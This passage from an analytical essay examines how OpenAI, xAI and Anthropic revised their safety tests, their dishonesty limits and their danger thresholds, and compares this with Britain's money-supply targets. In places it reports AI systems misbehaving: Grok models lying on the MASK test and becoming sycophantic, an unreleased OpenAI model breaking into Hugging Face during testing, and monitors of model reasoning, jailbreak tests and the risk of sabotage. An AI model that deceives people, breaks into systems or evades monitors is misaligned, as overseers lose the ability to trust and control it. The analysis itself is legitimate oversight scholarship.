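The change also helped OpenAI commercially, because customers dislike needless refusals. OpenAI's adoption of the method is therefore weak evidence of how the company would act if the safer measure made its products less useful, though this doesn't count against the method itself. The new measure is also harder for outsiders to check than refusals, which anyone can recognise. Judging whether a partial answer about nerve agents is dangerous, for example, requires a chemist.

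### OpenAI's tests of disallowed content

OpenAI has changed which conversations it uses to test its models. It publishes a safety report, or system card, with each major model, and one of the main figures is the share of answers that break none of its content policies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that the company's Standard tests had become "relatively saturated". It now reports Production Benchmarks, which resemble difficult conversations from real use and concentrate on cases that its existing models handled badly. GPT-5.4 did about as well as GPT-5.2 on these benchmarks, with statistically significant improvements on self-harm and non-violent crime.

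OpenAI deliberately chose conversations on which its models would score worse. This is some evidence of good faith, since a company that only wanted to look safe could have kept the old test. But a test built from one model's failures overstates how much later models improve. Suppose two models each fail in 1 percent of real conversations, but never in the same ones. On a test made of the first model's failures, the first scores zero and the second scores 100 percent, although they are equally safe. Some of the improvement in later models' scores may therefore come from how OpenAI chose the conversations.

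OpenAI has also added long conversations to its tests, in which a simulated user brings up self-harm, mental illness or emotional dependence on the chatbot. The earlier tests graded only the last answer, while the new ones grade every answer and report the share that follow the policy. That share can hide how failures are spread across conversations. If each of ten conversations contains twenty answers, one of them harmful, the score is 95 percent even though every conversation included a harmful answer. Also reporting the share of conversations without any failure would reveal this.

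Neither kind of test measures how often failures happen in ordinary use, so OpenAI tried a third kind for GPT-5.4. It removed identifying details from recent conversations with GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 write a new final answer to each, and used software to label the results. It estimated that 99.9534 percent of GPT-5.4's answers would not violate the harassment policy, which leaves about 466 violations per million answers. If people received a hypothetical 100 million answers a day, about 46,600 would violate the policy before OpenAI's other safeguards caught any.

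These estimates come much closer to what the public wants to know than a score on difficult prompts does. OpenAI acknowledges that traffic changes over time and that it can't faithfully reconstruct every setting in which people use the model, so it uses the estimates mainly to catch large deteriorations before release. Another weakness is that GPT-5.2 wrote all the earlier answers in each conversation. If GPT-5.4 tends to lead people gradually into dangerous territory, a test that replaces only the last answer won't detect it.

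OpenAI also replaced its test of jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. The old test used StrongReject, a public benchmark. In the new one, a simulated attacker adapts to the model's answers over several turns. This is probably more realistic, but SpaceXAI's results show that keeping an old test alongside a new one can reveal a worsening that the new one misses. On its own frequently updated collection of jailbreaks, SpaceXAI reports that compliance fell from 0.73 percent with Grok 4.5 to 0.04 percent with Grok 4.6. On StrongReject, it rose from 1.5 to 3.9 percent.

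OpenAI has kept several other older tests, some with known faults. The GPT-5.4 card still includes scores for resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. OpenAI says these tests come from the same data it used for training, so they don't show how the model would cope with new attacks. It has also kept a fairness test whose prompts it chose to be about ten times as difficult as normal traffic, and it divides the result by ten to compensate. This gives a very rough estimate of what the new test on real conversations measures more directly.

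The card includes two tests of whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning. GPT-5.4 did much worse than GPT-5 on both. OpenAI examined examples by hand and concluded that much of the decline probably came from faulty grading. In one test, the monitor often detected that the model was using a hint, but the grader counted this as a false alarm because the final answer showed no clear effect of the hint. OpenAI will leave both tests out of future cards until it has better versions.

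OpenAI is suspending two tests just after its model did badly on them, which could look suspicious. In its favour, it published the bad results first, explained the fault in detail, and admitted that it could not rule out every other explanation. It also promised improved versions, and readers can check whether it delivers them.

### xAI's limit on lying

OpenAI sets no limit for its content scores, so a bad result does not automatically stop a release. xAI set a limit for MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model will say things it does not believe. Testers put the model in a situation where it has a reason to lie, find out separately what it believes, and compare its answer with that belief. The model counts as dishonest on a question if it has a consistent belief and its answer explicitly contradicts that belief. Because answers are compared with the model's own beliefs,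 a model doesn't score better merely by knowing more facts.

xAI was under pressure to set some limit. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), dated 20 February, it had promised an updated policy within three months. The deadline passed, and in July Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, drew attention to the missing safety report for its newest model. On 20 August the company published both xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and the final policy. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the condition for releasing a model is "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". Grok 4 had a rate of 43 percent.

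| Model | Test | Dishonesty rate | Limit at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | MASK | 43% | Below 50% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | MASK | 71.9% | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.1 | MASK | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.20 | Modified MASK | 27% | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% | None |
| Grok 4.6 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% | None |

xAI exceeded the limit within about a week, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, with a rate of 71.9 percent. The post quotes xAI's reasons for going ahead, but the sentence that sets the limit makes no exception for programming models.

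Grok 4.1 followed in November. With reasoning turned on, its dishonesty rate was 49 percent, just inside the limit. The margin of error on 1,000 questions is about three percentage points either way, so the result could not show that the true rate was below 50 percent. xAI did not mention the limit in the card. It wrote that honesty training lowers the rate at which Grok 4.1 lies, which may be true compared with the same model before that training. But The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* pointed out that Grok 4.1 was more dishonest than Grok 4, both with and without reasoning. xAI had set no limit on sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistakes, which had risen from 7 percent to 19 percent with reasoning and 23 percent without.

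In December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which the company wrote to comply with California's SB 53, repeated the MASK limit unchanged. In April 2026, xAI reported 27 percent for Grok 4.20 on what it called a "modified version" of MASK, but did not explain the modification. For comparison, it gave Grok 4's 43 percent, the same figure it had published for the original test, and left out the higher rates for Grok 4.1. Readers can't tell how much of the improvement is real and how much came from the change in the test. xAI also released a mode of Grok 4.20 in which several copies of the model work together, but reported no MASK score for it because the test interferes with the instructions that each copy receives.

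xAI dropped the limit on 30 June. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) contains no numerical limits and follows the terminology of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the framework, the company decides whether a risk is acceptable by "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The framework doesn't explain why xAI dropped the old limits, although SB 53 requires large developers to justify material changes publicly.

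Grok 4.5 followed two weeks later, with a dishonesty rate of 0.67 percent. SpaceXAI had changed the grading so that a false statement no longer counts as a lie when the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. It also described the score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". In August, Grok 4.6 had a rate of 1.90 percent, nearly three times as high but still very low.

There is a good case for the new grading. If a user asks a model to play a swindler in a story, the swindler's lines are not the model's lies. But some role-play does deceive people. A company could instruct a model to pose as a satisfied customer, and readers of its reviews would not know it was acting. Also, if the new rule excuses a false statement whenever the model mentions a role in its reasoning, training for a better score could teach the model to mention roles more often rather than to make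 fewer false statements.

### A limit just above the current score

A company whose latest model scores 43 percent can meet a limit of 50 percent without improving the model, so the limit mainly prevents scores from getting much worse. Such a limit can be worth having if the company enforces it and lowers it as its models improve, but xAI did neither. A developer that trusted Grok 4.20's score of 27 percent could have lowered the limit to 30 percent.

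A limit close to current performance is little help in deciding how much risk is acceptable. xAI never explained why a model that lies on 49 percent of the questions should be fit for release and one that lies on 51 percent should not. It could have argued from experience, but that argument would also suggest that MASK is a poor choice for the limit. In its 2025 policy, xAI says that its models do not show high levels of concerning tendencies in real-world use. If Grok 4 caused no serious trouble at 43 percent, perhaps a model at 49 percent would not either, but this would suggest that a high MASK score has little to do with trouble in practice.

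The LessWrong post goes further, claiming that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". That is probably too strong. People who supervise an AI system often have to ask it what it has done, and its answers are less useful if it readily contradicts its own beliefs. But a model could do well on MASK because it resists pressure from users, and still deceive them in pursuit of its own aims. The test was too narrow to be the basis for xAI's only numerical limit on the risk of losing control of its models.

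xAI's other limit had a clearer connection with harm. Its models were to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The policy did not say whether this applied when users tried to get around the safeguards, and the answer mattered a great deal. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported that its filter missed 3 percent of restricted biology questions, but 20 percent when the questions came with an attack on the filter.

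### Better measures and convenient ones

| Score | Main fault | What its owner did | Effect on the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective's toxicity score | Mistakes harmless text by and about minorities for abuse | Is closing it without a successor | No longer has to run the service |
| Refusal rate | Rewards needless refusals and ignores severity | OpenAI began training models on the safety of the whole answer | More useful products |
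| OpenAI's Standard tests | Saturated | Replaced them with harder tests and added estimates for ordinary use | Lower published scores |
| xAI's MASK limit | Too loose, and the score counted role-play as lying | Dropped the limit and changed the grading | Fewer constraints and a much better score |

Of these changes, only OpenAI's move to harder tests made the developer look worse. OpenAI risked little by making it, since no release depended on the old scores. A more accurate measure would really test a developer's good faith if it forced the developer to delay a product, but that did not happen in any of the four histories.

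A metric can have a well-documented fault for years and then end for unrelated reasons, as the toxicity score did. OpenAI had sound technical reasons to change to safe completions and also stood to benefit commercially, so nobody outside the company can tell which consideration was decisive.

xAI's change is the hardest to defend, but the published figures don't support the simplest accusation, that it dropped the limits because its next model would have broken them. Grok 4.20 had scored 27 percent on the modified test, well below the limit. In July, SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.5, with all safeguards on, correctly refused 97.9 percent of dangerous biology questions and 96.7 percent of dangerous chemistry questions, which would have met the 1-in-20 limit if the test was comparable. The company may simply have rewritten its policy to match the European code. It could have done that and kept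 the numbers as well, and it has not said why it didn't.

Grok 4.5's score under the original grading is missing. SpaceXAI could produce it by grading the model's answers to the original questions both ways. A score near 30 percent would suggest that the MASK limit was not blocking the release. A score above 50 percent would mean that the company would have had to delay Grok 4.5 or break its own rule again if it had not adopted the new policy.

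## Rewriting the danger thresholds in company safety frameworks

xAI's limit on lying was a percentage on a named test. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly describe their limits in words. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. No test measures that directly, so the company has to decide whether a model has reached it.

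### How test results become a trigger

These limits are part of the companies' *safety frameworks*, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. To apply a framework, staff choose tests related to a dangerous ability. They often also set a score for each test, below which they will treat the ability as absent. If a model exceeds those scores, specialists run slower studies and write up the evidence, and executives decide. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders makes a recommendation and the company's leadership makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

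The result is a label such as "High capability", which determines the duties that apply. The label is in effect a headline metric with only two or three possible values, and customers, journalists and regulators can repeat it without reading the long document behind it. Credit ratings similarly turn analysts' opinions into a grade that a pension fund can write into its rules.

Judgement lets a company correct for a bad test, but it also gives commercial pressure another way to affect the result. Even if nobody trains on the test prompts, the people weighing the evidence may find it a little more reassuring than they otherwise would. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not think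 Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

Whether safeguards apply depends heavily on what the company has to show. Suppose its experts see a 40 percent chance that a model has the ability. Safeguards would apply under a rule that requires them unless the company can show that the model is well short of the threshold. They probably wouldn't under a rule that requires them only once the company determines that the model has reached the threshold. Anthropic adopted the first kind of rule in 2024, but its present threshold for automated research is the second kind.

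### Anthropic's thresholds from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

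By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy eight times. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, gives reasons for most of the changes. The changes below matter most for the thresholds.

| Version | Main change | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model's ability to replicate and survive by itself now prompts more testing instead of stricter safeguards; adds a threshold for AI research | Replication at that level does not warrant ASL-3 | Looser on replication, stricter on research |
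| 2.1, March 2025 | Splits the research threshold into automating entry-level work and dramatically accelerating progress; adds one for helping state weapons programmes | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 | Stricter on weapons, otherwise clearer |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and jailbreaks are a likelier route to misuse | Looser |
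| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the pledge to pause and the entry-level research threshold | Rivals, politics and inconclusive tests | Looser |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Redefines help with novel weapons | To track the threat better | Not comparable |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Counts AI's help with research only if progress as a whole speeds up | To catch the start of runaway progress | Looser, unless Anthropic always meant this |

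Anthropic changed some of its testing rules after it had trouble following them. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late in the first year. It then extended the interval for retesting a model from three months to six, though the requirement to retest also depended on compute. It had also promised that its tests would give a warning while a model was still a sixfold scale-up short of a threshold. It found that it couldn't predict capabilities well enough to design such tests, and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates.

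The second admission is good evidence that the sixfold margin had never meant much. The case for a longer interval between tests is weaker. Anthropic argued that frequent testing had crowded out thorough testing. That may be true, but a company could fix it by hiring more testers.

The timing of version 2.2 is harder to defend. In May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect, Anthropic dropped the requirement to protect its models from sophisticated insiders. Its argument is plausible for biological weapons, where the main worry is many users getting past the filters. But the changelog contains reasoning about threats and no measurements, and guarding against one's own engineers is presumably among the more disruptive requirements a security standard can include.

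It can be hard to tell whether a revision makes a threshold stricter or looser, as with Anthropic's redefinition of novel weapons. In February 2026 the threshold covered models that could significantly help an expert-backed team make weapons far more destructive than Covid-19. Since May it has covered models that can stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists, but the weapon need only be as destructive as the pandemic. The threshold therefore no longer covers a model that helps a great deal without replacing a specialist, but it now covers one that replaces a specialist in making a weapon only as destructive as Covid-19. Anthropic would have to test old and new models against both definitions to show which covers more.

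### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's old pledge was not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever anybody else did, but it was less absolute than many summaries of it. Under version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that was well short of the thresholds, or one that had passed them but had the right safeguards. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

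Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains that commitment. It separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Semafor quotes a board member who welcomed the end of "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

In a post on the new version of its safety framework, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this didn't show that the risk was high either. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate had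 turned against regulation. Third, one company might not be able to achieve the safeguards for higher levels on its own. A RAND report on protecting models from theft describes its highest standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

Only the first of these reasons concerns tracking, and it doesn't by itself justify dropping the pledge. When a test can't show whether a model is dangerous, a company can look for a better test or apply the safeguards as a precaution, and Anthropic says it had been doing the latter. The other two reasons concern what Anthropic would give up by keeping the pledge and whether it could keep it. Anthropic was at least open about this. It also says it considered defining the higher levels so that compliance would be easy, but rejected the idea as contrary to the policy's spirit.

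The argument behind these changes is that if a careful company stops while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Duffy and Eadicicco, in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, quote Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models.

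Suppose, for illustration, that four developers each have a 1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The total risk is about 3.9 percent. If one of them stops, the total falls to about 3.0 percent. Stopping fails to reduce the total only if the other three become more dangerous as a result, with each going from 1 percent to about 1.3 percent.

Anthropic's best evidence that one company's absence could matter is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first, and that lawmakers later drew on the same principles. But Anthropic had that influence when its policy was strict, and it may have less with a looser one. The argument is also stronger for some dangers than for others. Someone who wants help with a weapon can use the least careful chatbot available, so one company's restraint may change little. But if a model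 sabotages work inside Anthropic, Anthropic itself created that risk and could remove it by pausing, regardless of what its rivals did.

Gallagher, whose group the Midas Project tracks changes to companies' safety policies, thinks Anthropic gave up the limit because it was becoming inconvenient. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that this would happen to such policies. The timing gives some support to Gallagher's view. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating entry-level research, but that this was getting harder to rule out confidently and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it liked. Two weeks later it published a policy without that threshold. In the same week the Pentagon threatened to end a $200 million contract unless Anthropic gave up some of its safeguards, though Duffy and Eadicicco report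 no clear connection.

The charge is about half right. Crossing the entry-level threshold would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from a misaligned model and explain how it had reduced them. It had already published a report of roughly that kind for Opus 4.6, and version 3.0 has a similar reporting duty under a new threshold for models that could plausibly carry out sabotage. This limit was therefore easy to keep, and the ones that would have been hard to keep had not yet been reached. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while others went on, "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the pledge before it had to choose between keeping it and keeping up with competitors.

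### What replaced it

Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until it matches them. Neither promise covers the case Anthropic considers likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless.

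Anthropic also now publishes an overall argument about risk every three to six months. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the case on misaligned models in eight numbered claims, the first being that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This gives critics much more to examine than a label does. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument is good enough, and a reader who rejects one of the claims has no threshold to hold them to.

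The other replacement is a list of dated goals on which the company grades itself in public. The archive in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows a mixed but fairly candid record. Anthropic wanted an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match the outsiders it pays to look for them. Almost three months ahead of schedule, its automated system equalled or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of its filters. Anthropic postponed the first phase of a project on extreme security from May to September because it gave other security work priority. In October, 18 days after the target date, it retired a goal about keeping Claude's training in line with the Constitution, the principles it publishes for the model. It conceded that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended.

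If Anthropic misses a goal, it only has to write a paragraph of explanation. California's SB 53 adds little to this because, as Gallagher points out, Anthropic wrote a separate, much less detailed document to satisfy that law and kept its detailed commitments in the voluntary policy.

### Twice the pace of progress

The threshold for automated research matters most under the new policy because both promises to delay depend on it. In February 2026, Anthropic set it at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling the rate of progress or doubling each researcher's productivity, and in April Anthropic confirmed that it meant the rate of progress.

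The July version can trigger in two ways. In the first, Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has two parts:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
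2. Automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause, so that if the trend continues, progress will probably speed up further.

Because progress compounds, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and methods that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At twice the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold gain.

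Under the July revision, AI doesn't meet the threshold if it only makes up for a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. A ninefold gain is two threefold gains in a row, so AI has doubled what the pace would have been, but progress is no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may well stay steady, and that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. This reasoning is consistent, but it also means that AI could take over most of the research, short of replacing everyone, without triggering anything.

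The policy gives no unit for capabilities "as a whole", and a doubling in the pace of progress would be hard to detect in time with any unit. Suppose an index normally rises 10 points a year, and each model's score has a typical error of 2 points. If the pace doubled, the index would be 2.5 points above trend after three months. The typical error in the difference between two scores is 2.8 points, so nobody could be sure the pace had changed. After a year the gap would be 10 points and hard to miss, but by then the models would have made two years' progress at the old pace. The words "or expects" matter because they let Anthropic act before it has proof.

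In a prospectus filed on 2 November, before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic warned that it might imminently meet its threshold for AI self-improvement. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, it also admitted that it had not always noticed significant acceleration promptly. On 9 November, in the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, it wrote that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, observes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind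 inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* treats the announcement as a reassessment of future risk, not as a sign that AI can already improve itself unaided.

Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision, which seems relevant here. The share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. If those tasks used to take 26 percent of the research time and Claude now did them instantly, the other 74 percent would take as long as before, so the research as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic stresses in its definition that even twice as much research would not necessarily mean twice the progress.

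The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people still lead, or smaller, because people may give it the less important tasks. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index is decent evidence that automation is spreading quickly. METR also found that AI was already accelerating Anthropic's research, in a report mentioned in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest*. But nobody could tell from a share of 26 percent, or of 60 percent, whether progress had doubled.

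Meeting the threshold now commits Anthropic to less than it would have under the old policy, which promised safeguards before any further training or deployment of a model that could cause such an acceleration. The present plan is research on extreme security, full records of Anthropic's AI development that AI checks for problems, regular assessments of its models' behaviour, better red-teaming, and outside review of its Risk Reports. Anthropic intends the AI checks to flag training data that conflicts with the Constitution. Yet three weeks before declaring the threshold met, it said it no longer routinely ran one such check, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed.

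On 30 November, Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, and that six weeks was substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

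The six-week delay is the best evidence so far that Anthropic will make a real sacrifice when no rule forces it to. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz lists earlier examples that Amodei gave in reply to Nathan Calvin, including a previous delay to the Mythos model, and agrees that they were expensive. The six-week delay also seems to conflict with Kaplan's remark in February, since Anthropic evidently thinks that slowing down by itself can do some good. But nobody outside the company could have demanded the delay, and Anthropic alone will judge whether it is ready in January. Its shares had begun trading eleven days before the announcement, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, expects shareholders to increase the pressure on it to stay ahead.

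### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI wrote most of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the levels of dangerous capability to two, High and Critical. A model at High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well. OpenAI dropped the Medium level, for which it had used SWE-bench Verified.

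OpenAI also dropped persuasion as a category. Its framework now prioritises risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It didn't explain which of the five criteria persuasion failed. Gradual shifts in public opinion are hard to measure and leave some time to respond, but OpenAI offered no evidence that its earlier tests of persuasion had stopped working. The new framework is plainly looser on persuasion, because no degree of persuasive ability would hold up a release, though it is unclear how much the old rule would have constrained OpenAI.

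A clause in the 2025 framework also says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. The clause addresses the same worry that led Anthropic to drop its pledge, but it keeps the limit in place until a rival releases such a system, and it sets a minimum for OpenAI's safeguards. Its weakness is that OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions.

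A dispute in February 2026 showed that a company can change what its safety framework requires without rewriting it. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it classified as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that the framework then required safeguards against misalignment, in which the model itself pursues harmful aims. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work by themselves for long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler found the wording unambiguous.

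Under OpenAI's reading, the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, which the company says it has no robust way to evaluate. In 2025 it had put that ability on a list of research topics that did not yet meet its criteria for full tracking. This is a worse problem than the reading's fit with the wording, because no test result can trigger the safeguards if nobody can reliably test for the ability. The rule's text stayed the same, but it became looser in practice, and no independent body had the authority to settle the matter before the release.

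OpenAI reached the Critical level much sooner than it had planned for in its framework. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework, which no longer suited the systems the company was building. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives two causes: OpenAI had concluded that its forthcoming model, Astra, might be at the Critical level for cyber capability, and one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, during a test. On 1 September OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in that category, about seven months after its first High model. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers, which the framework allows if the safeguards are good enough.

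OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. A framework that ties safeguards to a capability label fails this way when the label is too low. OpenAI's new rule, which depends less on getting the label right, requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August, OpenAI has also applied this monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. The monitoring programs read signals inside the model at every token and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

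This is clearly stricter than before, and it adds about 20 percent to the computation, so about a sixth of all the computing in a monitored run goes to monitoring the model. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks. The evidence for the change was a real break-in, which is much stronger than the reasoning behind most revisions to either company's framework.

OpenAI's November proposals would make developers wait for better monitoring before they build more capable models, although OpenAI says that models have become harder to monitor. But the proposals are for the whole industry and set no level at which OpenAI itself must stop. The monitoring rule is the first thing to check when comparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework with the old one, because OpenAI could drop it without changing the definition of High or Critical, and would save a sixth of the computing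 in the runs it covers.

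## Dropping a target, from money supply to self-driving disengagements

Anthropic and OpenAI revised their thresholds too recently for anyone to see the full consequences. Governments have a longer history of dropping metrics. Britain set targets for a measure of the money supply called sterling M3, and California counted how often people took control of self-driving cars during tests. Both metrics stayed in official use for years after well-placed people had explained their flaws.

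### Britain's target for sterling M3

Sterling M3, or £M3, consisted roughly of the public's cash and all sterling deposits in British banks. According to *The long road to 1981*, a history based on official papers, British governments began to take money targets seriously between 1975 and 1979, to placate financial markets. The Conservative government elected in 1979 expected more from them. Its Chancellor, Sir Geoffrey Howe, thought inflation would fall only if money growth slowed for several years, and in March 1980 he announced a four-year plan. According to Hansard (1980), the record of parliamentary debates, he aimed for growth of about 6 percent in 1983–84, half the rate of the year before the announcement. The target range for the period to April 1981 was 7 to 11 percent.

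The plan relied on a stable relation between money and spending:

money stock × velocity = national income in current prices

Velocity is the number of pounds of income that each pound of money supports in a year. Suppose the money stock, as measured by £M3, is £50 billion and national income is £200 billion, so velocity is 4. If money grows by 9 percent and velocity stays the same, income also grows by 9 percent, to £218 billion. Suppose savers also move £5 billion into bank deposits from assets that £M3 doesn't count. £M3 has then grown by 19 percent, but income is still £218 billion. A chancellor who relied on £M3 would raise interest rates to prevent a surge in spending that wasn't going to happen.

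Something similar happened within months. Before 1980, the Bank of England had used a scheme called the corset to penalise banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks avoided the penalty by arranging credit for their customers in forms that £M3 didn't include. After the government abolished the corset in June 1980, much of this business returned to the banks' books, and £M3 rose far above its range. In his Budget speech the following March, Howe said that all the corset had achieved was "to make the published figures artificially low", and that they had been artificially high since its removal (Hansard 1981). He also blamed the recession for the rise.

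Officials could see that £M3, the targeted measure of the money supply, was a misleading guide to policy, and they partly ignored it. The Bank of England's main interest rate had reached 17 percent in November 1979. *Chronology of events* notes that it was cut to 16 percent in July 1980 to relieve companies, although £M3 was growing faster than its target allowed. The target called for higher rates, but a further cut of two points followed in November.

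In February 1981 Nigel Lawson, then a junior Treasury minister, was asked in Parliament whether £M3 was accurate. He replied (Hansard, 1981) that no single measure of money could fully capture monetary conditions, as the government had said in its own policy paper a year earlier. *The long road to 1981* finds that by then the targets had little support among senior officials at the Treasury and the Bank.

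Howe kept £M3 anyway. He wanted continuity, and he defended a broad measure of money because of its close links with public spending and borrowing (Hansard 1981). He lowered the target range to 6 to 10 percent for the next 14 months, but he measured growth from the level £M3 had actually reached, so the government never had to reverse the overshoot. Suppose the money stock was meant to grow from 100 to 109 but reached 118. If it then grows by 8 percent, it ends at about 127, while the original path would have led to about 118. A target that restarts from each year's result can get lower every year while the quantity it limits moves further from the plan.

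A year later Howe widened the target to a single range for three measures of money, one narrow and two broad (Fforde 1982, *Setting monetary objectives*). This reflected the uncertainty better, but it also made the target easier to meet. If each measure independently had an even chance of landing in the range, at least one would do so seven times in eight, and all three only once in eight. The government could therefore usually point to a measure that was on course.

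By November 1982 inflation was falling, and the Treasury had to explain why, after such rapid growth in £M3. A Treasury minister, Jock Bruce-Gardyne, said that monetary conditions in 1980 and 1981 had been "appropriately restrictive" (Hansard, 1982). He was probably right, but £M3 had indicated the opposite at the time, and the government had presented it as the main guide to whether policy was tight.

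Lawson, who succeeded Howe as Chancellor, suspended the £M3 target in 1985, more than four years after he had told Parliament that no single measure was enough. Britain then relied increasingly on the exchange rate and joined Europe's exchange rate mechanism in 1990. It adopted a target for inflation itself only after it had to leave the mechanism in 1992.

### Canada's quicker exit

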